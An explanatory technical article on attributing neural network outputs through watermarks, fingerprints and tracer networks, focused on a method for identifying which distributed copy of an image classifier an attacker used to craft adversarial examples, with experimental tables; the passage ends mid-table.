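# Adding traceable components to neural networks so that their outputs can be attributed

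## What can be traced to a model, and the basic terms

The owner of a neural network can add a component to it, or to the procedure that turns its scores into outputs, so that the outputs carry a recognisable trace. Any component added for this purpose is called a mark. An investigator who later finds one of the outputs can use the trace to work out where it came from. Some marks alter a classifier, a network that sorts inputs such as photographs into categories. Others alter how a language model's words are selected, or leave a faint signal in the pixels of a generated picture.

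Suppose a company sells a road-sign classifier to five makers of self-driving cars and gives each buyer its own copy. One buyer experiments with its copy until it finds a pattern of stickers that makes the network label a stop sign as a speed limit, then puts the stickers on a real sign. Cars that run the other copies misread the sign and drive past it. The seller recovers the sign and has to work out which copy the attacker used to design the stickers.

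In *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues gave each copy of a classifier a different tracer. A tracer is a small network that runs beside the classifier and adds its weighted output to the classifier's scores. On a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 kinds of sign, they attacked one copy out of five and collected 1,000 successful doctored images for each combination of attack and network. When the tracer's output was weighted most heavily in these trials, they correctly identified the attacked copy for 94.0 to 96.7 percent of the images, compared with 20 percent by guessing. They worked only with digital images, and a photograph of a weathered sign taken from a moving car would probably be harder to trace.

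### Four things a trace can identify

In the road-sign case, nobody doubts whose model it was, and the open question is about the copy. Other investigators have different questions, and a mark that settles one usually doesn't help answer the others.

Attribution often means determining which model produced an output, or whether a model in circulation actually belongs to someone else. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Miqu, a language model that leaked onto the sharing site Hugging Face in 2024. The owner of a leaked model needs evidence that the model is its own, possibly after strangers have retrained or compressed it.

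A provider may instead want to know which user, or which individual request, led to an output. The mark must then carry a payload, a string of bits such as a user number. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, note that such marks strengthen accountability but also require the provider to manage keys and identities. Many marks have no payload. For example, the mark in text from Claude, Anthropic's language model, identifies only Claude. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), neither the mark nor its key contains information that could reveal the user, the organisation or the conversation.

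The last target is the input or data source behind an output. A publisher that wants to be able to check whether a model was trained on its articles can plant strings of invisible characters, or pairs of cues and replies, in the text before releasing it. It can later prompt a suspect model and see whether the planted material appears in the output. Liu and colleagues describe both techniques. A positive result gives evidence about the training data but does not identify who typed the prompt.

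### Added marks, fingerprints and attached labels

To add a mark, the owner chooses a key, a secret value that determines the mark's pattern, and builds the mark in before releasing the model or the output. The owner can then check a suspect item by running a detector that uses the same key.

A passive fingerprint is a trait the model already has, so it needs no preparation. It may be a statistical pattern in the network's weights (the numbers learned in training), its answers to a set of probing questions, or the words it tends to use. The investigator measures the trait in the suspect item and compares it with measurements from known models. Commercial detectors of AI writing work in a related way. They have no key, so they look for phrases that language models overuse. Anthropic mentions overuse of the word "quietly".

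Fingerprints don't reduce output quality, and they work on models already in circulation. But two models with similar designs and training data can have similar traits, so Liu and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as probabilistic. Fingerprints can't help the road-sign seller tell five copies of one file apart, because the copies are identical until the seller adds distinguishing traits.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Liu and colleagues point out that one group calls a secret trigger with a prearranged response "instructional fingerprinting", while another calls much the same mechanism "backdoor watermarking". The trigger is an added mark because an owner puts it in the model on purpose. "Watermark" is best kept for a hidden, keyed pattern in text or media.

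Attached metadata accompanies a file without changing its content. An image file that Claude produces, for example, comes with a Content Credential, a cryptographically signed note in a format that camera makers and photo editors also use. The signature makes the note hard to forge, but a screenshot or a change of file format can remove it, as Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains. A text watermark is in the words themselves, so copying and pasting the text preserves it.

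Researchers began to build ownership marks into neural networks around 2018, mainly by training image classifiers to give odd, prearranged answers to a few secret inputs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a keyed method for language models in 2022. Kirchenbauer and colleagues followed in 2023 with a scheme that favours a secret, shifting part of the vocabulary. In 2024, Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, which it had tested on live traffic to its Gemini chatbot. Wide deployment came in 2026, when the European Union's transparency duties for generated content took effect on 2 August (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text and now lists 19 Claude models that mark their text. OpenAI published its plans on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.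 Two days later, Kohli announced a standalone Google platform for checking media in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). Google says more than 180 billion items carry its SynthID watermark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

### Scores, margins and decision boundaries

An image classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class before choosing a label. For example, the logits for a photograph might be 4 for "stop", 3 for "give way" and 0 for "speed limit". The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

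pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ is its probability. The three logits become probabilities of 72, 27 and 1 percent, and the classifier returns "stop".

The margin is the gap between the highest logit and the next highest, here 4 − 3 = 1. If we alter the photograph gradually so that the logit for "give way" rises, the margin is zero when it reaches the logit for "stop", and any further rise changes the label. The inputs at which the label switches form the decision boundary. A photograph with a small margin usually lies close to this boundary.

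An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that it crosses the boundary, while a human still sees the original. How an attacker finds one depends on access. With white-box access the attacker can read the network's weights and calculate which change to the pixels will shrink the margin fastest. With black-box access the attacker can only submit inputs and look at what comes back. The buyers in Fang and colleagues' setting have the black-box kind at its most meagre: the network sits in a sealed chip or behind an online service and returns a bare label without any scores. (Some authors add "grey-box" for partial access to the internals.)

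An attacker can still fool a network that returns only a label. In one standard method, the attacker starts with a picture that the network labels "speed limit" and changes it step by step towards the photograph of the stop sign, querying the network at each step. The label changes when the picture crosses the boundary between the two labels. The attacker then searches along that boundary for the picture that looks most like the original photograph.

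The finished adversarial example sits just across the boundary of the copy that the attacker queried. If the seller has given each copy a slightly different boundary, the example's position is evidence of which copy it came from. The seller also has white-box access to all five copies and can run the doctored sign through each tracer separately. An example that fools only one copy is easy to trace, because the seller can try it on all five. Fang and colleagues point out that tracing matters most for examples that transfer, meaning that they also fool copies the attacker never queried.

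### Drawing one token at a time

A language model is in one respect a classifier whose classes are tokens, the entries of a vocabulary. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model takes in the text so far, computes a logit for every token and turns the logits into probabilities with softmax. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. This random drawing, called sampling, is why one prompt can yield many different answers.

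Suppose that the logits after "The weather today was cold and" are 4 for "overcast", 3 for "grey" and 0 for "windy", and that all other tokens have negligible probability. The probabilities are again 72, 27 and 1 percent. A setting called temperature changes how often less likely tokens are drawn. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before it applies softmax. At T = 0.5, "overcast" rises to 88 percent. At T = 2, it falls to 57 percent and "windy" rises to 8 percent. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100 percent.

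Entropy measures how much real choice there is at a step. In bits, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. In the weather example, the entropy is 0.53 bits at T = 0.5, 0.93 at T = 1 and 1.28 at T = 2.

A text watermark depends on this entropy. In Anthropic's version, the key and the few preceding words determine the random draw, so the holder of the key can later check whether a passage matches the draws the key would have produced. The key can't affect the choice where only one continuation is right, as in Anthropic's examples of "2 + 2 =" and the word after "Principia" in the title of Newton's book. Computer code and light proofreading therefore carry little of the watermark. On six older Claude models, text may also not reliably carry it when a developer changes the temperature or the related settings that cut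 unlikely tokens from the draw.

### Detection as a statistical test

The detector counts many small coincidences in a passage and tests whether there are too many for chance to explain, because no single word can show that the passage has a mark.

Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates watermarking with a paragraph that has eight places where another word would have worked as well. At each place, the key divides the candidate words into matches and non-matches. Seven of the eight words match in the watermarked paragraph, compared with four in ordinary writing, which is about what chance would give. A fair coin lands heads at least seven times in eight tosses with a probability of 9 in 256, or 3.5 percent, so seven matches suggest a watermark but don't establish one.

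The z-score puts such results on a common scale. It is the distance between the count and the count that chance would give, in units of the typical random spread (the standard deviation). For k matches in n places, each with chance p of matching by luck,

z = (k − np) / √(np(1 − p))

Seven matches out of eight gives z = (7 − 4)/√2 ≈ 2.1. A longer passage with the same proportion of matches gives stronger evidence. With 70 matches in 80 places, z rises to 6.7, and a fair coin would give at least 70 heads in 80 tosses less than once in 600 billion attempts. This calculation assumes that the tosses are independent, but matches in real text are not fully independent because a repeated phrase repeats its matches. The detector has to allow for this repetition or it will overstate the evidence.

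The detector reports a mark when a passage's score exceeds a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of marked passages that the detector reports as marked, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked passages that it wrongly reports as marked. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. For OpenAI's text watermark, Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector identifies about 80 percent of marked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1 percent.

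When marked text is rare, even a detector with a very low false positive rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Phan and colleagues give an example of one million documents, of which one in a thousand is marked. Their detector finds 90 percent of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It raises 900 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 47.4 percent of its alarms are correct. Without other evidence, a flagged document is slightly more likely to be unmarked than marked.

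Fang and colleagues identify which of several copies an attacker used by comparing the tracers' responses to the doctored sign and selecting the copy whose tracer responds most strongly. This rule has no threshold, so it selects one of the five copies even if the attacker used some other network. Their accuracy figures apply only if the source is among the five.

### Detectability, output quality and resistance to change

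A designer wants a mark that can be detected reliably, leaves the outputs as good as before, and survives any later changes to them. These aims conflict. A watermark that favours matching words more strongly reaches a convincing z-score in fewer words, but it also makes the model use more words that it would otherwise seldom produce. A weaker watermark needs a longer passage, and editing is more likely to make it undetectable. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rate falls from about 80 percent to 17 percent once a quarter of the words change.

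One way to make the pattern more resistant to editing is to put it in the meaning of whole sentences, so that replacing a word with a synonym doesn't damage it. Phan and colleagues note that this takes more computation, because the system may have to generate several candidate sentences and discard most of them.

People disagree about how much marking a text reduces its quality. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports the complaint that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replies there that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, after discussing it with major providers. The complaint is too sweeping, because a mark that only replaces the source of the random draws can leave each word's overall probability unchanged.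 Loss of quality is easier to measure in a classifier. A heavier tracer makes the copies differ more, and the seller can count how many more ordinary road signs each copy then gets wrong.

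## Adding a tracer network to an image classifier

The road-sign seller wants five copies that agree on ordinary signs but have slightly different weak points. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (Zhang, Tann and Chang, 2021) had already described a seller who gives every buyer a different copy, which was meant to keep a picture that fools one copy from fooling the others. Fang and colleagues used the same setting but planned for attacks that still succeed. They wanted the differences between copies to leave a trace in the doctored picture, even though the seller can't know how the attacker will make it.

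### One classifier with a different tracer in each copy

The seller trains a single ordinary classifier, C, and puts the same C into every copy. Copy i also contains its own tracer, Tᵢ, and adds the tracer's weighted scores for a picture x to C's:

Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + α Tᵢ(x)

The copy returns the class with the highest total. Fang and colleagues scaled C's scores to lie between 0 and 1 and the tracer's between −1 and 1. The tracer's scores are multiplied by the weight α, which is 0.15 in all the tracer results below. A tracer can therefore raise or lower a class's score by at most 0.15 and shift the gap between two classes by at most 0.30. If C scores "stop" 0.6 higher than any other class, no tracer can change the label. Where C's margin is small, the tracer can change the label, so the decision boundary differs slightly from copy to copy.

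The method depends on buyers having only black-box access. A buyer with access to their copy's weights could switch off the tracer and attack C alone.

### Making the tracer easier to attack than the classifier

An attacker who sees only labels can still estimate which small changes to a picture will shrink the margin fastest. The estimate covers C and the tracer together, because the attacker can't query one without the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one small change lowers the margin of "stop" over "speed limit" by 0.02 in C, while another change of the same size lowers it by 0.40 in the tracer. If the tracer's weight is 0.15, the second change takes 0.06 off the total margin, three times as much as the first. An efficient attack will favour the second change, so the finished picture will contain a pattern that acts on this tracer.

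The tracer has to be easier to attack than C for this to happen. Fang and colleagues set two further requirements. The tracer should use the same kinds of visual features as C, so that an attack suited to C also affects the tracer. Its classes should not overlap with C's, so that the changes that push C and those that push the tracer don't interfere much with each other.

They met these two requirements by training the tracer as part of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from the list. The encoder, which does the compressing, becomes the tracer. (Theirs was a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number, and the rebuilding half works from a random draw based on them.) They trained the autoencoder on the same pictures as C, which gives the two networks a similar feature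 space. But the autoencoder learns only to rebuild pictures, without labels such as "stop sign", so the tracer's outputs have no fixed relation to C's classes. The tracer has as many outputs as C has classes only so that the copy can add the two networks' outputs together.

To make the tracer easy to attack, Fang and colleagues added a second training objective, which they call the trap loss. They gave the encoder each picture twice, once clean and once with faint random noise ξ, which added less than 0.01 to each pixel value. The trap loss compares the two lists of outputs:

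L_trap = cos(T₀(x), T₀(x + ξ)) − cos θ

T₀ is the tracer in training. The first term is the cosine similarity of its two outputs, each a vector with one score per class. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The designer chooses θ, the angle that the noise should create between them. At 15°, the noise hardly changes the tracer's output. At 75°, it changes most of the output, and an attacker can easily push such a tracer across a boundary. The full training objective is this trap loss plus 0.001 times the autoencoder's own loss.

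As printed, the formula is a difference in which cos θ is a constant. Minimizing this difference would turn the two arrows in opposite directions whatever the value of θ. But the measured accuracy varies strongly with θ, so the training presumably drives the difference towards zero, for instance by minimizing its square.

Training produces one tracer, T₀, and the seller makes all the others by reordering its outputs:

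Tᵢ(x) = πᵢ(T₀(x))

Here πᵢ is a permutation, a fixed reordering of T₀'s outputs for copy i. The score for "stop" might come from T₀'s second output in one copy and from its third in another. A pattern that raises "speed limit" and lowers "stop" in the first copy's tracer then affects other classes in the second copy's tracer. Fang and colleagues let any two permutations agree in at most one position.

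In a preprint of the same work, the team trained each tracer separately with a noise-sensitive loss. Reordering takes much less computation because each new copy needs a new permutation but no new training. However, every copy then contains the same T₀. A buyer who extracted T₀ could in principle make a picture that would be attributed to somebody else's copy, but would still have to discover or guess that copy's permutation.

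### Finding the source copy

When the doctored picture turns up, the seller feeds it into every copy and records the totals and the tracer's scores. In a copy that the picture fools, the highest total belongs to the wrong label. The second highest probably belongs to the right one, because the picture lies near the boundary between the two. For each copy, the seller subtracts the tracer's score for the right label from its score for the wrong label:

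dᵢ = Tᵢ(x)[wrong] − Tᵢ(x)[right]

The copy with the largest difference is the suspected source.

Suppose there are three copies and four classes, in the order "stop", "give way", "speed limit" and "no entry". The buyer of copy 2 made the picture of the doctored sign. In this example, which uses invented numbers, T₀'s four outputs for the picture are 0.1, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.6. Copy 1 uses them in this order. Copy 2 starts from the second output and uses −0.7, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Copy 3 starts from the third and uses 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.7. C scores the sign 0.60 for "stop", 0.62 for "speed limit" and much lower for the other two classes.

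| Copy | Tracer, "speed limit" | Tracer, "stop" | Difference | Total, "speed limit" | Total, "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 1.3 | 0.710 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.635 | 0.630 |

All three copies misread the sign, so the seller can't tell its origin from the labels. The tracers' differences are 0.1, 1.3 and −0.1, and the seller correctly picks copy 2.

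C contributes the same amount to every copy, so the copy with the largest difference is also the one the picture fools by the widest margin. In the example, the attacker pushed the picture well past copy 2's boundary. If the attacker had stopped as soon as copy 2 changed its label, any picture that also fooled copy 1 would almost certainly have fooled it by more, and the seller would have blamed the wrong buyer.

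A copy that still classifies the sign correctly ranks "stop" first, which reverses the subtraction. The seller can avoid this by setting both labels in advance, since anyone can see that the sign is a stop sign.

### Accuracy with five copies

Fang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of pictures: CIFAR-10 (10 classes of small images), German traffic signs (43 classes), and mini-ImageNet (100 classes). For each set, they built classifiers of two common designs, ResNet and VGG, and ran the same five-copy test on each. Every figure in the table below is based on 1,000 pictures.

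All four attacks need only the classifier's output labels. The Boundary attack moves a picture of another class towards the original. HopSkipJump and QEBA use random noise to estimate the direction in which the margin shrinks fastest, and QEBA needs fewer queries. SurFree uses the geometry of the boundary to search without this estimate. The table gives the percentage of pictures that Fang and colleagues traced to the right copy.

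| Pictures and network | Boundary | HopSkipJump | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 97.8 | 90.2 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 95.7 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 94.7 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| mini-ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.5 | 94.2 | 96.4 | 93.3 |
| mini-ImageNet, VGG19 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 92.7 | 93.3 |

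With 1,000 pictures, a figure near 95 percent typically varies by chance by about 0.7 percentage points either way, so the smallest differences in the table could be due to chance. The larger differences favour ResNet.

These tracers all used θ = 75°. To test the effect of the angle, Fang and colleagues trained T₀ at six settings and traced QEBA attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Tracing accuracy was 31.8 percent at 15°, 80.0 at 30°, 94.5 at 45°, 95.1 at 60°, 98.0 at 75° and 95.0 at 90°. At small angles the tracer isn't much easier to attack than C, and the attack leaves little trace in it. Fang and colleagues suggest that at 90° the output changes so much with the noise that an attack struggles to find the best way to push the tracer. The fall from 98.0 to 95.0 is too large to be explained by which 1,000 pictures were used, though training the tracers again might change either figure. The method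 doesn't need a finely tuned angle, since every setting from 45° upwards gave an accuracy of at least 94.5 percent.

Fang and colleagues also tested five tracers with random, untrained weights against HopSkipJump. These tracers gave the copies different boundaries, but tracing accuracy was only 14.9 to 32.6 percent across the six classifiers, compared with 90.2 to 97.5 percent for trained tracers. Different boundaries alone are therefore not enough for accurate tracing. Fang and colleagues attribute the gap to the trap loss, but the random tracers also lacked the autoencoder training. The experiment with the angles is better evidence for the trap loss because it changed only θ.

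### When the tracer's scores stay flat

A trace fails when the attack causes a misclassification by changing C's scores and hardly affects the tracer's. Suppose C alone now gives "speed limit" 0.70 and "stop" 0.55, and the differences for the three tracers are 0.09, 0.04 and −0.02. All the copies misread the sign, but no tracer stands out. The rule still selects the largest difference and attributes the attack to copy 1, although it came from copy 2.

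Fang and colleagues explain the weaker results with VGG by citing earlier evidence that VGG networks are less robust than ResNets, so an attacker has less need to go through the tracer. They recommend that the seller choose a robust design for C, which is practical because the seller builds it.

They explain SurFree's results in a similar way. An attack that doesn't estimate the steepest direction may miss the steep slopes that the trap loss creates. This explanation fits the ResNet classifiers, where SurFree has the lowest accuracy in all three rows of the table. It fits VGG less well, because there pictures from SurFree were easier to trace than those from HopSkipJump or QEBA on both CIFAR-10 and mini-ImageNet.

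An investigator can often distinguish the source tracer's response from that of an uninvolved tracer. Fang and colleagues made ten tracers, attacked one copy, and compared the differences from the source tracer with those from the other nine. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It was between 0.81 and 0.93 when they compared the source tracer with another tracer, and averaged between 0.03 and 0.09 when they compared two tracers that the attacker hadn't used. A seller could attack the copies before selling them, record what the source and the other tracers normally return, and accuse nobody when the largest difference looks like one from an uninvolved tracer.

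### Issuing more copies

With K classes, the permutations allow at most K(K − 1) copies. The tracing rule uses only two of T₀'s outputs in each copy, one for the wrong label and one for the right label. Two permutations agree in at most one position, so no two copies can use the same ordered pair of outputs. There are K(K − 1) such pairs, so the limit is 90 copies for CIFAR-10, 1,806 for the traffic signs and 9,900 for mini-ImageNet.

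To get past this limit, Fang and colleagues also scrambled the tracer's input. They cut the picture into non-overlapping 4 × 4 blocks and shuffled them in a different order for each copy before passing the picture to T₀. C still received the unshuffled picture. With five copies, scrambling identified the source 96.5 to 99.8 percent of the time. Scrambling can also be combined with the permutations, and each new scrambling allows another K(K − 1) copies. In tests with ten copies, the combination identified the source of 94.9 to 98.7 percent of the pictures, about the same as permutations alone.

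With more copies, an uninvolved tracer is more likely to return the largest difference, but the measured effect is small so far. Across six settings (HopSkipJump and QEBA on each of the three ResNet classifiers), the average error rate rose from 3.5 percent with five copies to 3.9 percent with ten. If every added copy had an equal and independent chance of returning a larger difference than the source, the rate would have more than doubled, to about 7.6 percent.

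The errors therefore probably come mostly from a few pictures with a flat response. On these pictures the rule does no better than chance, so it will be wrong four times in five with five copies and nine times in ten with ten. Going from five copies to ten would raise the error rate by about an eighth, which matches the measured rise.

Extending these results to hundreds of copies would be risky. Fang and colleagues estimated accuracy for two to ten copies by drawing one difference at random from the source's distribution and the rest from an uninvolved tracer's. The estimates agreed closely with real traces, and the researchers suggest using the same method for larger numbers. But as the seller uses up the permutations, more and more copies will share one of their two outputs with the source. In the earlier example, a fourth copy might take its "speed limit" score from the same output as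 copy 2 and its "stop" score from another. Its response would then partly match copy 2's, making the two harder to tell apart. A test with ten copies includes few that overlap in this way.

### Masking pixels instead of adding a network

Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, traced attacks without a second network. Each copy of their classifier masks a different random selection of pixel values by setting them to zero before classifying the picture. Changing a masked value does not affect that copy's answer, so an adversarial example made by attacking the copy should contain only small changes to those values. An investigator looks for the copy whose masked values the attacker barely changed.

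In the code for *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (2023), each mask covers 100 of the 3,072 colour values in a 32-by-32-pixel picture by default, or about 3 percent. The seller trains one base classifier and divides it into a head (the first few layers) and a tail (the rest). All copies share the tail, but the seller briefly retrains the head for each copy on pictures with that copy's mask.

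If the investigator has the original picture, the program subtracts it from the doctored one and adds up the changes at each copy's masked positions. It rules out any copy that still gives the right label. It then adds a penalty to each remaining sum, which grows as the copy becomes more confidently wrong, and picks the copy with the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues' penalty favours the copy that the picture only just fools, which makes sense if attackers stop soon after the label changes. Fang and colleagues' rule instead favours the copy that the picture fools most, so it needs an attack that has pushed the tracer further.

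The investigator often doesn't have the original picture. The seller of the road-sign classifier could photograph a clean stop sign, but the photograph wouldn't match the attacker's starting picture pixel for pixel. Without the original, the program runs the doctored picture through each copy's network under every copy's mask. It then divides the network's confidence under its own mask by its total confidence under all the masks, and a low ratio points to that copy. It adds the same penalty as before, which requires the investigator to know the right label. With the default 50 copies, this takes 2,500 combinations of network and mask. Fang and colleagues' method doesn't require the original picture either, and because all their permuted tracers share T₀, a single run of T₀ provides the scores for every tracer.

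Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024), in *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, tested a version of the masking method in a student project supervised by Minhao Cheng, the lead author of the 2023 paper. They had ten copies, one attacker and the original picture, so guessing would identify the source 10 percent of the time. They used two attacks that read the classifier's scores. SimBA tries one change at a time, and they traced 95.7 to 97.4 percent of its pictures. NES estimates the best direction from random noise and leaves some unnecessary changes in the masked positions. Its pictures were harder to trace, at 91.0 to 94.6 percent.

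These figures are similar to Fang and colleagues', but the tests differ in important ways. Hu and colleagues counted only examples that fooled at least one copy besides the attacker's, and Cheng and colleagues' code applies the same filter. Fang and colleagues counted every successful example, including those that fooled only one copy and were easy to trace. But their attackers saw only labels, and their investigator did not have the original picture.

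Masking can also reduce accuracy more than adding a tracer does. Hu and colleagues masked about half of the input because their design also had to deal with colluding buyers. Average accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 91.9 to 89.7 percent for ResNet18 and from 91.0 to 80.9 percent for VGG16. Adding a tracer at a weight of 0.15 reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on every classifier that Fang and colleagues tried. Cheng and colleagues' masks remove far less of the picture, so the VGG16 result is weak evidence of how much their original design reduces accuracy.

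### Later work on tracing

Several later projects also deal with copies of a classifier but have another aim or start from different evidence. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) also involves a seller and buyers, but it focuses on stopping an attack on one copy from working on another. *BlackCATT* (2026) describes a way to trace leaked copies in federated learning, where several participants train a model together. Each participant's copy learns its own responses to a set of trigger inputs. An investigator who finds a leaked copy can query it with those inputs. This requires access to the leaked model, whereas Fang and colleagues can start with a doctored picture and the seller's own copies.

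The seller also has to prepare before the attack. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) proved in *Identifying Adversary Characteristics from an Observed Attack* that a defender can't identify the attacker from an observed attack without additional knowledge, because more than one attacker could have carried it out. Tracers and masks give the seller some of that knowledge, but only about copies that already contained them when the attacker began to experiment.

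## Setting the weight of the tracer

Before issuing any copies, the seller has to choose the tracer's weight, α. A heavier tracer leaves a clearer trace in an attacker's pictures, but it also changes the labels of more ordinary pictures. The seller can calculate an upper limit on how many labels change, but has to measure the rest.

### How far a tracer can move the decision boundary

Suppose C gives its highest score to class a, and b is any other class. In copy i, the gap between the two totals is

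Mᵢ(x)[a] − Mᵢ(x)[b] = (C(x)[a] − C(x)[b]) + α(Tᵢ(x)[a] − Tᵢ(x)[b])

The tracer's scores lie between −1 and 1, so the last bracket is lowest, at −2, when the tracer gives −1 to a and 1 to b. The tracer can therefore reduce the gap by at most 2α, so it can change the label only if C's margin is smaller than 2α, which is 0.30 at α = 0.15. Fang and colleagues don't specify how they scaled C's scores. If the top class always gets exactly 1, a picture is at risk only if its runner-up scores above 0.70. If they used softmax probabilities, which add up to 1, a picture can be at risk only if its top class gets less than 0.65.

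In copy i, the boundary between a and b consists of the pictures for which C(x)[a] − C(x)[b] equals α(Tᵢ(x)[b] − Tᵢ(x)[a]). On these pictures, C's two scores differ by at most 2α, so doubling α doubles the width of the band that contains the boundary. On a given picture, most tracers will change the gap between the two scores by much less than 2α. With α = 0.15, for example, a tracer whose score for b is only 0.4 higher than its score for a changes the label only if C's margin for a over b is below 0.06.

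Accuracy on ordinary pictures can therefore fall by at most the share that C labels correctly with a margin below 2α. The drop is usually smaller, because the tracer also corrects a few of C's mistakes.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, a later version of the paper that introduced the seller and buyers, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that the top two softmax scores are almost always far apart on clean test pictures. They used this gap to mark each copy without a second network. Each copy shuffles the classifier's scores, multiplies the shuffled scores by a weight and adds them to the original scores. The weight for CIFAR-10 is 0.8. If a picture scores 1 for "ship" and almost nothing for the other classes, its total is 1 for "ship" and 0.8 for whichever class the shuffle pairs with it, so the label doesn't change.

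At this weight, the marked copies averaged 94.0 percent accuracy and the unmarked classifiers averaged 96.3 percent, although the paper describes the weight as having no effect on accuracy. Some of the difference may come from the particular classifier that was marked, since accuracy among the unmarked ones had a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

### Accuracy and tracing at different weights

Fang and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary pictures at five tracer weights, starting from 0 (no tracer). The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

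| Pictures and network | α = 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 94.30 | 94.24 | 94.24 | 94.07 | 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.68 | 93.64 | 93.63 | 93.63 | 93.57 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 96.19 | 96.14 | 96.07 | 95.72 | 95.09 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 97.59 | 97.52 | 97.36 | 96.84 | 95.52 |
| mini-ImageNet, ResNet50 | 81.81 | 81.73 | 81.56 | 81.52 | 81.38 |
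| mini-ImageNet, VGG19 | 75.81 | 75.80 | 75.75 | 75.73 | 75.70 |

As the tracer's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.20 in steps of 0.05, the average accuracy loss across the six classifiers is 0.05, 0.13, 0.31 and 0.70 percentage points, more than doubling at each step. Most of the loss is on traffic signs. Of the 12,630 signs in the standard test set, the VGG16 classifier misreads about 95 more at a weight of 0.15 than it does without a tracer, and about 261 more at 0.20. Fang and colleagues therefore left 0.20 out of their tracing experiments.

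Tracing improves as the tracer's weight increases, but each increase helps less than the last. The next table gives the percentage of QEBA pictures traced to the correct one of five copies.

| Pictures and network | α = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 94.4 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 73.1 | 90.5 | 92.8 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | 84.7 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 81.0 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
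| mini-ImageNet, ResNet50 | 89.0 | 94.4 | 96.4 |
| mini-ImageNet, VGG19 | 80.6 | 88.6 | 92.7 |

Across all four attacks and six classifiers, average tracing accuracy was 85.3 percent at a tracer weight of 0.05, 92.8 percent at 0.10 and 94.9 percent at 0.15. For every classifier, raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.10 improves tracing substantially with little loss of classification accuracy. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 helps less and lowers the VGG16 road-sign classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point. The SurFree attack is still a reason to use 0.15, because on CIFAR-10 with VGG16 the share of its pictures traced rose from 70.0 percent at 0.05 to 87.8 percent at 0.10 and 94.2 percent at 0.15.

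The same weight can reduce accuracy much more with one tracer than with another, because the label depends on α multiplied by the tracer's scores. A tracer that gives strong scores to ordinary pictures will change more labels than one whose scores stay near zero until somebody disturbs the picture. In the preprint, where the team trained a separate tracer for each copy, adding the tracers lowered accuracy on mini-ImageNet from 73.12 to 68.14 percent. None of the mini-ImageNet classifiers in the published version lost more than half a point. The preprint's classifier was also less accurate to begin with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tracer design. But a loss of five points is too large for a seller to assume that a weight that was safe with one tracer will be safe with another.

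### Pictures that also fool other copies

An overall tracing rate counts both pictures that fool only the attacked copy and pictures that also fool other copies. The tracing rule picks the copy that a picture fools by the widest margin, so it can hardly fail when the picture fools only one. Correct answers on those pictures are therefore no evidence that the tracer works well.

Fang and colleagues separated the two groups for the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 classifier, again with five copies and 1,000 successful examples per row.

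| Attack | α | Fooled only the source | Also fooled another copy | Transferable ones traced (%) | All traced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
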